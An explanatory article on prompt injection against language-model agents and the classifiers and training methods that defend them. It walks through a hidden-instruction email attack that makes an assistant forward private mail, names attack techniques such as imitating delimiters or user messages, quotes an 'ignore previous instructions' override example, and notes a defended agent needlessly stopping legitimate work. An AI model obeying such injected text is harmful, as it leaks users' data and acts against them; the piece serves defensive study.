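# Prompt injection and the input and output classifiers that guard language-model agents

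## What prompt injection is and how an agent becomes exposed to it

Prompt injection is an attack on software built around a language model. An attacker places text where the model will read it, and the text makes the model follow the attacker's instructions instead of its user's or developer's. The attack matters most for agents, which are language models that run in a loop with tools for searching files, sending email or running code. An agent that follows the wrong instructions may delete a file or send an email, in addition to writing something wrong as a chatbot would. One common defence is a guard classifier, a separate model or program that judges text or actions and can block, alter or flag them.

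### The agent loop

A language model takes in a sequence of text and computes which token is likely to come next. A token can be a short word, part of a longer word, or a punctuation mark. The model produces its answer one token at a time, adding each to the sequence before computing the next. Its context window is the largest number of tokens it can take in at once, though people also use the term for all the text the model is processing at a given moment. The answer depends only on that text and on what the model learned in training.

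The model's context window begins with the system prompt, standing instructions that the product's developer writes and that users normally do not see. The user then adds a request. In an agent, tools also add material that neither the developer nor the user wrote.

The developer gives the model a list of tools, such as one that searches a mailbox and one that sends a message, with a description of each. To use a tool, the model generates a tool call, a short piece of structured text that names the tool and the values to run it with. The model cannot run the tool itself, so the software around it executes the call and appends the tool result to the context window. The model then runs again on the longer text and generates either another call or a final answer.

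*The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 78 papers, sorts the inputs to this loop by how far the agent can trust them. It classes the system prompt and the user's request as trusted, and tool results as untrusted because the agent does not fully control the environment that returns them. All of these inputs go into a single context window, separated only by text markers, and a model can mistake text from one input for text from another.

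### An inbox with one bad message

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its model Claude Fable 5.1 illustrates the attack with an email assistant. Spelled out through the loop, with a few details filled in, the case runs like this:

1. The user asks the assistant to summarise today's inbox. The assistant's software places the request after the system prompt and the tool descriptions, and runs the model on the whole text.
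2. The model generates a tool call for today's messages.
3. The software executes the call, and the mail server returns twelve messages. Eleven are ordinary. The twelfth comes from an outsider and contains a sentence in white type on a white background, which tells the reader to forward the past month's internal messages to an outside address.
4. The software appends all twelve messages to the context window as a tool result. The white type hides the sentence from a person, but the model receives it as text like any other.
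5. The model runs again. If the attack fails, it generates a summary. If the attack succeeds, it generates tool calls that find the internal messages and forward them to the outsider.
6. The software executes those calls from the user's own account, and the mail leaves.
7. The model writes the summary that the user wanted. The user may notice nothing.

The outsider needed only an email address, because the assistant already had permission to read the mailbox and send from it. Anthropic regards any agent that can both read private data and act for the user as exposed, and notes that an attacker can send the same message to a thousand inboxes without choosing a victim. The attacker also needs a way to get text to the agent, which an inbox provides by accepting mail from outsiders. Without a tool for sending mail, the assistant could not forward anything, though the hidden sentence might still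 distort its summary.

A guard classifier can run at two points in this sequence. An input classifier runs between steps 3 and 4 and inspects the twelve messages before they enter the model's context window. An output classifier runs between steps 5 and 6 and inspects the proposed forwarding before the software carries it out. (It can also check the final answer in step 7, which may itself contain private data or a harmful link.) The input classifier can examine the suspicious sentence but cannot determine whether the model will act on it. The output classifier has a specific action to evaluate, but because people sometimes do want their mail forwarded, it has to determine whether this user did.

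### Who attacks and who is harmed

The programmer Simon Willison gave the attack its lasting name in September 2022. That May, a Twitter user had written of "prompt injection", and Jonathan Cefalu of the company Preamble had reported the flaw to OpenAI as "command injection". The early cases were direct, meaning that the user typed the offending text. In February 2023, for example, a Stanford student got Microsoft's Bing Chat to reveal its internal guidelines and its code name. That same year, Kai Greshake and colleagues described indirect prompt injection, in which the text sits in content the application fetches, as in the email example. They showed it working against systems built on OpenAI's models.

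A jailbreak is a third thing, an attempt by the user to make a model produce what its developer forbids.

| Attack | Who supplies the text | How it reaches the model | Who usually bears the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct prompt injection | The user | The user's own message | The developer of the product |
| Indirect prompt injection | An outsider | A tool result, such as an email, web page or file | The user, or the organisation running the agent |
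| Jailbreak | The user | Usually the user's own message | The developer, and anyone the forbidden output helps to hurt |

Definitions of prompt injection vary. Google describes direct injection as a user jailbreaking a chatbot, while Willison has argued for keeping prompt injection and jailbreaking separate. His distinction is more useful for building a classifier. A filter against jailbreaks can look for forbidden content, such as a request for help with a weapon, but an injected instruction may contain nothing forbidden. A request to forward last month's mail, for example, is legitimate when it comes from the mailbox's owner, so whether it is an attack depends on its source.

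A prompt injection can be accidental under the definitions that Proofpoint, a security company, uses in *Notes from Underground*. The definitions come from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes software security guidance. For example, a colleague might end an email with "please send this round to the whole team". The colleague means this for a person, but an agent might follow it as an instruction.

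### Injection outside the laboratory

For several years, nearly all the evidence on prompt injection came from researchers testing whether they could attack systems. Measurements of how other people use it are recent, and show many crude injections but very little documented damage.

Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026) report the largest count in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*. They searched for 3,963 phrases typical of injections across 1.2 billion web addresses, about half of the October 2025 snapshot of Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. They added a few thousand results from two services that scan machines connected to the internet, then checked the matches by automatic grouping and manual review. Of 31,206 matches, 15,387 were real injections, on 11,722 pages. The others were harmless uses of the same phrases, as in tutorials and news articles about the attack.

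Few of these injections resemble the email example. More than half, 8,469, are meant to make a model produce garbage. Roughly 4,100 come from site owners who want to stop AI systems from reusing personal or copyrighted material, and about 3,100 are traps meant to make a bot reveal that it is a bot. Only 13 are meant to extract data. About 70% of the injections are in parts of a page that a browser never displays. Khodayari and colleagues also fed injections to 13 models in 5,200 trials. The highest compliance rate was 8%, among smaller models that received the page as plain text. The rate fell to between 0.2% and 1.1% when the input preserved the page's structure.

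These figures probably undercount the more careful attackers, because a search for known phrases misses people who use other wording, and a web archive holds no email. Google scanned the same archive with pattern matching, its Gemini model and human review. Its scan had the same blind spots and found a similar mix of pranks, attempts to promote a business in AI summaries, notices meant to keep bots away, and a small number of unsophisticated attempts at theft or destruction. Google also found that the malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but it did not give the underlying counts.

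Later reports describe attackers with clearer aims. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, July 2026) reports that the security company Zscaler found websites with hidden text meant to push agents into making cryptocurrency payments. Proofpoint found sellers on criminal forums advertising tools, from about $150 a month, that generate emails, PDF files, calendar invitations and web pages containing injections. Some calendars add invitations automatically, so an assistant may read one before its owner has accepted it. Proofpoint had not yet seen the email technique in regular or large-scale use. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that by October the security company Barracuda had found phishing emails aimed at human readers that also contained hidden instructions for AI assistants.

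In June 2025, researchers at Aim Labs disclosed that they had used a single crafted email to make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, reveal private data in a demonstration. Microsoft had fixed the flaw the month before and knew of no customer whose data had leaked.

Prompt injection reportedly led to real damage in a case involving Cline, a company that makes a coding agent. Cline used another agent, powered by Anthropic's Claude, to sort problem reports filed on the code-hosting site GitHub. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680*, an unknown actor reportedly combined an injection into this sorting agent with a weakness in Cline's build system to obtain the credentials for publishing Cline's software. On 17 February 2026, that actor published an unauthorised release that installed another AI agent, OpenClaw, on the machines of people who had not asked for it. LWN's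 *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026), relaying an account from the grith.ai blog, reports that the injection was in the title of a problem report and that the release was downloaded about 4,000 times over eight hours.

Cline maintains that the release delivered no malicious code, and it found no evidence that user data had leaked. The outcome seems to have been mild because of what the intruder chose to install. As in the inbox example, the agent was exposed because it read text that a stranger could write and ran close to something worth stealing.

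### Measuring attacks and defences

A classifier typically gives each item a score and flags the item if the score exceeds a threshold. Its true positive rate is the share of real injections that it flags, and its false positive rate is the share of harmless items that it flags. Suppose a classifier flags 90 of 100 emails that contain injections and 20 of 1,000 that don't. Its true positive rate is 90% and its false positive rate is 2%. Lowering the threshold never lowers either rate, so a developer who does this to catch more attacks will generally also get more false alarms.

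Both rates describe the classifier alone. An injection that the classifier misses does no harm if the model ignores it, so researchers also test the complete agent. The attack success rate is the share of attacks that achieve the attacker's goal. In the email example, an attack succeeds only if the agent sends out the private messages. Utility is the share of legitimate tasks that the agent still completes with a defence switched on. Both measures are needed because a classifier that discarded every incoming message would reduce the attack success rate to zero but prevent the assistant from summarising the inbox.

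Researchers measure attack success in two ways, and the results can differ widely. The rate per attempt is the share of all attempts that succeed. The rate per scenario is the share of scenarios, each with its own task and attacker's goal, in which at least one of a fixed number of attempts succeeds. The rate per scenario is the relevant measure for an outsider who can send 200 emails and needs only one to succeed.

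A simple formula connects the two under one assumption. If every attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then all k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k, and at least one succeeds with probability

1 − (1 − p)^k.

A defence that stops 99 attacks in 100 can be weak protection against an attacker who keeps trying. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 10% after ten attempts, 63% after 100 and 87% after 200. Cutting the chance per attempt to 0.1% still leaves an 18% chance after 200 attempts.

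Real attempts are not independent, however. In one of Anthropic's tests, an automated attacker built by the security company Gray Swan made 200 attempts in each of 40 coding scenarios. With the detectors for prompt injection switched off, 9.26% of attempts on Claude Fable 5.1 succeeded (an older Claude model answered most of the requests in its place). At that rate, 200 independent attempts would all fail about four times in a billion, so at least one attempt should have succeeded in every scenario. That happened in only 31 of the 40, because the successes were concentrated in scenarios where the attack worked repeatedly. A browser test with ten attempts per scenario showed the same pattern. The success rate was 2.64%, from which the formula predicts at least one success in about 26 of the 110 scenarios, but only 10 had one.

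A formula that uses the first attempt's success rate can also underestimate the risk, because an attacker who learns from each failure may be much more likely to succeed on the last attempt than on the first. The rates per attempt and per scenario are therefore not interchangeable, and a rate per scenario means little without the number of attempts it covers.

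## Why language models follow instructions hidden in their inputs

An agent's model receives everything in its context window, from the system prompt to the latest tool result, as one sequence of tokens. It computes the next token from the whole sequence, using the same arithmetic for an email's text as for the request to summarise it. The model has no separate channel for instructions, and no step that checks who wrote a sentence before the sentence can affect the answer.

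The role markers that label each part as the system prompt, the user's message or a tool result are also tokens. Many developers reserve special tokens for them, so an outsider cannot type a genuine marker into an email. Markers work because the model was trained on many examples in which text after a user marker was a request and text after a tool marker was information. The model learned a tendency from those examples, and other text in the sequence can outweigh it, so even a genuine marker lacks the fixed effect of a command in a programming language.

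Attackers often exploit this by imitation. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public attack competition that Gray Swan ran with several AI developers and government institutes. After the competition, the researchers replayed 2,679 successful attacks against 15 models. Attacks that imitated formatting and delimiters succeeded about 30% of the time, as did attacks that imitated earlier messages from the user or the assistant. Attacks that imitated the model's own reasoning succeeded 27% of the time.

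Models also follow hidden instructions because of how they are trained. A model first learns to continue all kinds of text. Developers then train it on instructions paired with good responses, and in most of these examples the good response does what the instruction asks. The instruction can be anywhere in the input. A user might paste in a page of exam questions and ask for the answers, or upload a form and ask the model to fill it in as the form directs. This training rewards the model for following instructions wherever they appear, and includes few examples where it should ignore a clear instruction. *RAISED* (Dhouib, Elliker and colleagues, 2026) lists among the known defences models that are built for one task and never trained to follow instructions. These models have little tendency to follow injected instructions, but they cannot serve as general assistants.

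### The comparison with SQL injection

Willison named prompt injection after SQL injection, a similar but older problem. A website that looks up a customer's orders sends its database a command in SQL, a language for querying databases. Many early websites built this command by inserting whatever the customer had typed. A customer who typed a fragment of SQL instead of a name could change the command, for example to make it return everyone's orders.

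The standard fix is the parameterised query. The program sends the command with a placeholder for the name, and the database works out what the command does. The program supplies the name separately, and the database treats it only as a value to look up, so nothing the customer types as a name can alter the command. The programmer doesn't need a list of known attacks or a way to judge which names look suspicious.

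The UK's National Cyber Security Centre argued in December 2025 that prompt injection has no cure like the one for SQL injection, and might never have one. A database settles what a command means before it handles the data, whereas a model only predicts the next token from all the text so far. The centre advised developers to limit the damage that a successful attack can do.

Some researchers have tried to build the missing separation into the model by marking each token's internal numbers with the priority of its source. The model still has to learn how to use that mark, and ignoring every instruction from outside would not work. Unlike a database, which never needs to execute a customer's name, an agent often needs to act on what a tool returns. Dhouib and colleagues give the example of a website that directs the agent to enter a code sent to the user's inbox. An agent that ignored such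 directions could not finish the job. It needs to distinguish directions that serve the user's request from those that don't, and it can't do that from the source of the text alone.

*Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?* (Egor Zverev and colleagues, 2025) introduces a way to measure this separation. The researchers add a short instruction, called a probe, to an ordinary task. If the model obeys the probe, a recognisable word appears in its answer. They run the model once with the probe among the instructions, where it should obey, and once with the probe inside the data, where it should not. The score counts only the probes that the model obeys among the instructions, and is the share of those that it does not obey inside the data. If a model obeys 100 probes among its instructions and still obeys 70 of them inside the data, its score is 30%.

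None of the models that Zverev and colleagues tested achieved high separation. Better prompts and further training either raised the score only slightly or made the model less useful. The test is limited evidence about today's agents, because the models are now old, each trial is a single exchange without tools, and the probes are harmless. A model that answers a stray trivia question in a document might still not follow an instruction there to forward someone's mail. The results do confirm that how a model treats an instruction depends only loosely on where the instruction appears.

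### Marking the untrusted text

The easiest defences to implement change the text around the model's inputs without changing the model. A developer can put delimiters around each tool result and add a line to the system prompt telling the model not to follow instructions between them. An attacker can imitate the closing delimiter so that the injected sentence appears to be outside the marked region. Choosing new random delimiters for every request makes this harder.

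Keegan Hines and colleagues at Microsoft developed the idea further in 2024 under the name spotlighting, which has three versions. The simplest puts delimiters around the untrusted text. Another, datamarking, inserts a special character between the words, so that the text is marked throughout instead of only at its ends. The third encodes the text so that it looks nothing like an ordinary request, which requires a strong model because weaker ones make mistakes when decoding it. In tests on OpenAI's GPT models, spotlighting cut the attack success rate from more than 50% to less than 2% with little effect on task performance, though the tests used attacks written beforehand.

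Dhouib and colleagues mention a related technique, prompt sandwiching, which repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. All of these methods are easy to add to an existing agent. But the developer's guidance about the marks, the repeated request and the attacker's text all reach the model in the same token sequence, and each method relies on the model to follow the guidance or the request over the attacker's text. Marking untrusted text makes the model more likely to respond correctly but doesn't guarantee that it will.

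### Training the model to leave injected instructions alone

Training can strengthen a model's tendency to give some instructions priority over others. In 2024, Eric Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI proposed an instruction hierarchy, in which the system prompt outranks the user and the user outranks tool results. They generated training examples with instructions at different levels. If a lower-ranking instruction was compatible with the higher-ranking ones, the target response followed both. If it conflicted with them, the target was the response the model would have given without it. These examples include clear instructions that the model should not obey, which ordinary instruction training mostly lacks.

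StruQ, which Sizhe Chen and colleagues published the same year, borrows more directly from the parameterised query. Its software puts the instruction and the data in separate marked fields, and strips anything resembling a field marker from the data. The researchers then train the model on a mixture of clean inputs and inputs with an injection in the data field. In both cases the target is a correct answer to the genuine instruction. The objective is ordinary supervised fine-tuning, which raises the probability of each token of the target answer:

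loss = −Σ log p(next token of the target answer | input, including any injection).

The separation is only partly like that of a database, because code enforces the fields only until the text enters the model. After that, the separation depends on the model's training.

SecAlign, a successor to StruQ, pairs every injected input with two answers, one that performs the user's task and one that obeys the injection. It then trains the model with preference optimisation, which raises the probability of the first answer relative to the second. Unlike supervised fine-tuning, this also shows the model what to avoid. Meta SecAlign applies an improved version, SecAlign++, to large open-weight models, which anyone can download. SecAlign++ takes the preferred answers from the model being trained instead of an outside source, so that training is less likely to change the model's general style.

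*PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that StruQ, SecAlign and Meta SecAlign all use training inputs built from templates or hand-designed injections. A model trained this way may learn to resist only a few recognisable kinds of attack. In the Gray Swan competition, people could try new wordings against the 70-billion-parameter Meta SecAlign model, and Dziemian and colleagues group it with the generally less robust open-weight models.

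### Keeping the agent useful

A model can also learn the wrong lesson from these examples, because it sees many cases in which following a tool result is a mistake and few in which it is necessary. In an example from Dhouib and colleagues, a user tells an agent to change a password without further help. The original model fetches the verification code through its tools and finishes the job, but the model with defensive training stops and asks the user for the code. This failure occurs without any attack, so an excellent attack success rate would not reveal it.

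RAISED is their attempt to train resistance without this side effect. It uses two copies of the same model, a frozen one that acts as teacher and one that learns:

1. The frozen copy invents small tool-use tasks, with working tools and a program that checks success. Prompts steer it towards tasks in which a tool result contains directions that the agent needs to follow.
2. The frozen copy solves the tasks. At every token of its solution, the researchers record the probabilities that it gives to the possible next tokens.
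3. In a separate role, the frozen copy writes injections and places them in some of the tool results.
4. The learning copy receives the same histories, some clean and some with injections. Training adjusts it until its next-token probabilities match those that the frozen copy produced on the clean version.

Training minimises the KL divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another and is zero when the two are identical. If q is the frozen copy's distribution on the clean history and p is the learning copy's distribution on the clean or injected history, the loss is the sum of D_KL(q ‖ p) over all the recorded positions. Suppose the frozen copy, given a clean inbox, assigns 90% probability to the first word of a summary and almost none to a call that forwards mail. The learning copy is trained to assign the same probabilities when the inbox also contains the attacker's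 sentence. Both histories contain the legitimate instructions, so the objective does not discourage the model from following them.

To isolate the effect of the training objective, Dhouib and colleagues trained Gemma-4-12B, an open-weight model from Google, on the same 5,000 examples with three different objectives. They then compared each trained version's predictions with the original model's on 500 ordinary questions. By one measure of KL divergence, supervised fine-tuning shifted the predictions 44 times as far as RAISED's objective did, and preference optimisation shifted them 29 times as far. The researchers do not claim to have proved that this drift causes the loss of usefulness.

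They also tested the model on AgentDojo, a widely used benchmark that plants injections in simulated everyday tasks for agents. RAISED cut the attack success rate from 39.5% to 1.0% and lowered utility on clean tasks by one percentage point. SecAlign++ was equally robust but lowered utility by seven points. Under attack, the share of user tasks that the agent completed rose from 64.0% to 80.5% with RAISED, because the agent no longer abandoned the user's task for the attacker's. These results are strong, but the attacks were fixed and chosen without reference to the model under test, so the results do not show how RAISED fares against an attacker who studies its responses.

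| Method | Training data | Objective |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction hierarchy | Generated examples with compatible and conflicting instructions of different rank | Give the answer that respects the higher-ranking instruction |
| StruQ | Clean inputs and inputs with templated injections | Raise the probability of a correct answer to the genuine instruction |
| SecAlign | Injected inputs, each with a correct and a hijacked answer | Raise the probability of the correct answer relative to the hijacked one |
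| Meta SecAlign | As for SecAlign, with correct answers from the model itself | As for SecAlign |
| RAISED | Tool-use tasks, solutions and injections from the model itself | Match the original model's predictions on the clean version |

### More attacks in training do not guarantee a safer agent

If templates are too narrow, one remedy is to generate attacks automatically and train the agent on all those that work. He and colleagues tested whether a larger collection of attacks produces a safer agent. They used two published attack generators, RL-Hammer and PISmith, which both train a language model to write injections by rewarding it whenever one succeeds. They targeted two small open-weight models, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B, using 560 pairs of a user task and an attacker's goal.

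Against Qwen3-4B, PISmith succeeded at least once on 68.75% of the pairs and collected 7,132 working injections, while RL-Hammer succeeded on 33.39% and collected 4,282. The researchers then trained fresh copies of the models on each collection, some with supervised fine-tuning and others with reinforcement learning, which lets the agent act and rewards it for finishing the user's task without doing the attacker's. They then tried three unfamiliar attacks on 40 AgentDojo cases and recorded the highest of the three success rates.

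| Model and training method | After training on RL-Hammer's attacks | After training on PISmith's attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 27.5% (11 of 40) | 47.5% (19 of 40) |
| Qwen3-4B, supervised fine-tuning | 15.0% (6 of 40) | 12.5% (5 of 40) |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reinforcement learning | 25.0% (10 of 40) | 27.5% (11 of 40) |
| Llama-3.1-8B, supervised fine-tuning | 15.0% (6 of 40) | 20.0% (8 of 40) |

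PISmith's larger collection of injections left the agent easier to hijack in three of the four comparisons. But against Llama, the two generators collected nearly equal numbers of injections, 1,783 and 1,671, so those comparisons provide little evidence about the effect of more attacks. The collections differed clearly in size only for Qwen3-4B, where the larger one left the agent much easier to hijack with one training method and slightly harder to hijack with the other.

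The comparison is also between two trained agents, so it does not show that training on attacks is worse than no training. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) reports that the researchers chose these 40 cases because simple attacks had already succeeded in them against an unprotected Qwen3-4B. Training on either collection therefore made that model harder to hijack. The experiment does show that the number of successful attacks is a poor guide to how much protection training on them will give.

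The likely reason is that once a generator finds a trick that works, such as telling the agent that the user's task is already complete, it can keep earning reward by repeating the trick across tasks. Both generators include terms that encourage variety, but these respond to differences in wording. RL-Hammer's developers had noticed that their generator met the variety requirement by changing capital letters and adding irrelevant text.

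To test this explanation, He and colleagues had a language model describe the strategy behind each successful injection and condensed the descriptions into a dictionary of strategies. They then measured how well the dictionary explained a separate set of attacks, on a scale from 0 to 1. RL-Hammer's score levelled off at about 0.20 on Qwen3-4B and 0.35 on Llama, and PISmith's stopped improving after about a fifth of the run. These results depend on another language model's ratings, but they are consistent with the generators rewording a few strategies.

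The paper's own system, PIPETTE, gives the attack generator an extra reward for novelty, equal to 1 minus this explanation score if the attack succeeds and zero if it fails. A successful attack that known strategies explain almost completely, with a score of 0.9, receives a novelty reward of only 0.1. By the end of the run, PIPETTE's dictionaries scored about 0.60 on Qwen3-4B and 0.77 on Llama. Fixed attacks almost never worked on agents trained with the full system, and attackers who kept revising their text succeeded in at most 10% of the 40 cases.

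The same experiments show that careless training can make an agent much less useful. Supervised fine-tuning on RL-Hammer's attacks reduced the share of clean AgentDojo tasks that Qwen3-4B completed from 61.86% to 49.48%, and the share that Llama completed from 40.21% to 15.46%. PIPETTE avoided this loss on Qwen3-4B, which completed 64.95% of clean tasks after training, according to Zorz. Like RAISED, PIPETTE gives the agent feedback on individual tokens. A single reward for the whole task would not distinguish an agent that ignored the attack but stopped early from one that obeyed the attacker.

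### How well current models resist

These studies used small models. The most informative comparison for large commercial models comes from the Gray Swan competition and the benchmark developed from it.

The competition had 41 scenarios, in which agents used business tools, wrote code or operated a computer screen. The attacker controlled one piece of outside content, saw the preceding conversation and knew exactly which action to trigger. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent took the harmful action and hid it in its final answer. Dziemian and colleagues report that 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, most of them from 2025, and that 8,648 succeeded. Every model was vulnerable, with success rates per attempt ranging from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants succeeded at least once against Opus 4.5 in 13 of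 37 scenarios and against Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37.

General ability explained little of this variation. Gemini 2.5 Pro and the Chinese model Kimi K2 scored similarly on a test of graduate-level science, but attacks succeeded nearly twice as often against Gemini. Dziemian and colleagues attribute the differences mainly to each developer's training methods. The 44 attacks in their collection that had beaten Opus 4.5, the most robust model, succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on the other models. None of the attacks that had beaten the open-weight model Qwen3 VL worked on Opus 4.5.

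Gray Swan turned attacks from its competitions into a fixed benchmark, and Anthropic published results on an enlarged version in September 2026. That version has 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks, selected because they worked on many models. An attacker's chance of succeeding at least once against Claude Fable 5.1 was 0.1% with one attempt, 0.7% with ten and 1.0% with fifteen. With fifteen attempts, the chance was 4.8% against Claude Opus 5, 6.5% against Claude Fable 5 and 9.2% against Gemini 3.7 Flash, the best model from another developer. For most of the others, it was between 24% and 53%.

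These figures depend on the test conditions. Gray Swan tested the Claude models without safeguards specific to prompt injection, but with the classifiers that block misuse in areas such as cyberattacks and biology. When one of those classifiers flagged a request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered in place of Fable 5.1. This happened in 23% of runs and in about half of those involving code. The substitution does not seem to have lowered the attack success rate, since attacks succeeded in one of the 1,653 runs that Opus 4.8 answered and four of the 5,471 that Fable 5.1 answered itself. Gray Swan tested other developers' models through their public services, which may have had their own safeguards.

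Selecting attacks that succeed on many models makes the benchmark harder than a random sample of attempts would. But people wrote these attacks against earlier models, and Anthropic reports results only for models that were not targets in the competitions, because attacks tailored to a model make it look worse than its rivals. The benchmark therefore measures how well a model resists attacks that nobody designed for it. The organisers also gave each participating developer the attacks on its own models, which could help the company's later models resist similar attacks.

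Changing the attacks can shift the scores considerably. The news site The Decoder reported that, in an earlier version of the benchmark, the attack success rate after fifteen attempts was 2.0% for Opus 5 and 2.8% for Fable 5. Both rates more than doubled in the September version, which added nine scenarios and 670 attacks. Anthropic had also started running the tests with its misuse classifiers on, but the new attacks are the more likely cause of the increase, because Fable 5 was slightly less robust when it answered directly than when the older model took over.

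An attacker trained for the purpose does far better. Anthropic reports that a stronger version of Shade, Gray Swan's automated attacker, succeeded in 56.87% of attempts on Fable 5.1 and 90.93% on Opus 5 in 40 coding scenarios, again without injection safeguards. Shade had trained on the same scenarios, an advantage that few real attackers would have. All the successes recorded for Fable 5.1 came through the older fallback model, and none of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to one. That is impressive, but the misuse classifier did not route requests at random, so the older model may have received the more aggressive attacks. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which also reports tests with Shade, notes that Gray Swan trained the attacker against Claude. Shade is therefore a poor tool for ranking different developers' models.

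Evidence on the newest models is sparse. Anthropic has since replaced Fable 5.1 (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). According to figures OpenAI released in October, GPT-6 Sol resisted 99.99% of direct attacks on the instruction hierarchy and 97.13% of indirect injections (Cross, *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, 2026). OpenAI used its own test, so its results cannot be used to rank GPT-6 Sol against Claude. The security company PromptArmor describes its benchmark, *FrontierBreach*, as the only one known to have produced successful attacks on Google's Gemini 4 Carbon.

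### Whether training can close the gap

The argument for training models to resist injection is that results have improved quickly. In the replayed competition attacks, the success rate fell from 45% on Gemini 2.5 Pro to 16% on Gemini 3 Pro. On the September benchmark, it fell from 6.5% on Fable 5 to 1.0% on Fable 5.1. A model can be useful without the guarantee that a parameterised query provides. People also receive instructions and information through the same channel, and most of them learn to ignore a suspicious email. On this view, the lack of separation between instructions and information makes resistance harder to learn but doesn't set any particular limit on how good it can become.

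The structural view starts from the fact that a low success rate describes only the attacks tested, whereas a parameterised query also protects against attacks that nobody has invented. The rates for Opus 5 and Fable 5, for example, rose after Gray Swan enlarged its benchmark. Dziemian and colleagues report that close variants of a single attack, which presents the conversation as a simulation, worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models from several developers. They take this as evidence of a weakness in instruction following itself and call for defences outside the model. According to The Decoder, OpenAI said in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

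The evidence supports the optimists' claim that training has made the best models very hard to hijack with known attacks written for other models. It also supports the structural claim that no published method yet guarantees a limit on what a new attack can achieve. It is still unclear how much effort it takes to find the attacks that still work. Fable 5.1's direct answers to Shade suggest that this effort is growing, but they come from one developer's model under unusual conditions.

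The optimistic view implies that external classifiers will matter less over time. If a model follows only one injected instruction in a thousand, a classifier has few attacks left to stop, and its false alarms on ordinary email may do more harm than those attacks would have done. So far, this applies to very few models. Developers have a strong reason to add a classifier now if a quarter or half of known attacks succeed against their model after fifteen attempts.

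The structural view implies that some protection must always sit outside the model, but it does not straightforwardly support using classifiers. Most guard classifiers are also trained models that read the attacker's text, and they can't guarantee that they will catch every attack. A classifier can still help if it fails on different attacks from the agent's model, because an injection then has to get past both. If both tend to miss the same attacks, the classifier adds much less protection than its detection rate suggests.

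## Small text classifiers that screen inputs before the model reads them

A guard classifier only has to label text, so it can be far smaller than the model it protects. Meta's Llama Prompt Guard 2, which developers can download and run themselves, has versions with 22 million and 86 million parameters. The smallest agent model in the experiments above had about 4 billion. *LlamaFirewall* (Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2025) describes Prompt Guard 2 as one part of a larger set of guards for agents, which Meta runs in production.

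### From a tool result to a verdict

Suppose the mail server in the inbox example returns its twelve messages as a single tool result of 2,400 tokens. An agent that uses Prompt Guard 2 as its input classifier would handle the result like this:

1. The software splits the text, because Prompt Guard 2 accepts at most 512 tokens at a time. Two of these mark the start and end, which leaves 510 for the text, so the result fills five windows.
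2. A tokeniser converts each window into tokens. Meta modified the standard tokeniser so that stray spaces and broken-up words are less likely to disguise a familiar attack.
3. An encoder represents each token as a list of numbers and revises the lists over several layers, using the tokens on both sides. (The agent's model, which has to generate text, uses only the tokens that come before.)
4. A final layer converts the encoder's numbers for the start marker into two outputs, one for the label "benign" and one for "malicious".
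5. A formula turns the two outputs into a score between 0 and 1.
6. The software takes the highest score among the five windows and flags the whole result if that score exceeds the threshold.

If the two outputs are z_b for benign and z_m for malicious, the score is

score = e^(z_m) / (e^(z_b) + e^(z_m)).

The score depends only on the difference between the classifier's two outputs. It is 0.5 when they are equal and 0.95 when the "malicious" output is 3 higher. In an example in Meta's *How to use LlamaFirewall*, a question about tomorrow's weather scores 0.0. A demand to ignore previous instructions scores 0.95, and the software blocks it.

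Taking the highest score across a document's windows lets one suspicious paragraph flag the whole document. DragonHPC's documentation for *dragon.ai.inference.prompt_guard_utils.PromptGuard*, a program that runs the classifier on long texts, describes the same rule. Averaging the scores would let an attacker hide one bad sentence in a large amount of ordinary text. But with the highest score, every harmless window adds another chance of a false alarm. If 1% of harmless windows exceed the threshold, independently of one another, a harmless document has a 5% chance of a false alarm with five windows and an 18% chance with twenty.

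Researchers often set the threshold at 0.5. *Defending Against Prompt Injection with DataFilter* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses this value because Prompt Guard's scores are mostly below 0.2 or above 0.8, so the exact threshold between them makes little difference. Other developers decide what false positive rate they can accept, then choose the threshold that achieves it on a set of test examples. Hugging Face's *prompt guard oss small* documents a similar classifier whose threshold keeps false positives at or below 1% on such a set. A version of Prompt Guard 2 retrained for document retrieval needed a threshold of 0.98 to meet a 2% target, according to Hugging Face's *Llama Prompt Guard 2 86M GEOInjection*.

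### What the classifier has to screen

A classifier that screened only the user's message would pass a request to summarise an inbox and never receive the email containing the injection. The agent may fetch dozens of tool results during one task, and the software has to screen each one before adding it to the context window. The user's message still needs screening for direct injections and for text pasted from elsewhere. Meta's *LlamaFirewall Architecture* applies Prompt Guard 2 to user inputs and to untrusted content such as web data.

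Tool results also differ from the text many classifiers were trained on. *Can Open-Source Guardrails Really Protect AI Agents?*, a post on Mozilla.ai's blog, points out that most guard models are trained on an agent's inputs and outputs, not on the data moving around inside it. A mail server's reply, with its field names, addresses and quoted threads, looks little like a typed question. Meta recommends retraining Prompt Guard 2 on examples from the application it will protect.

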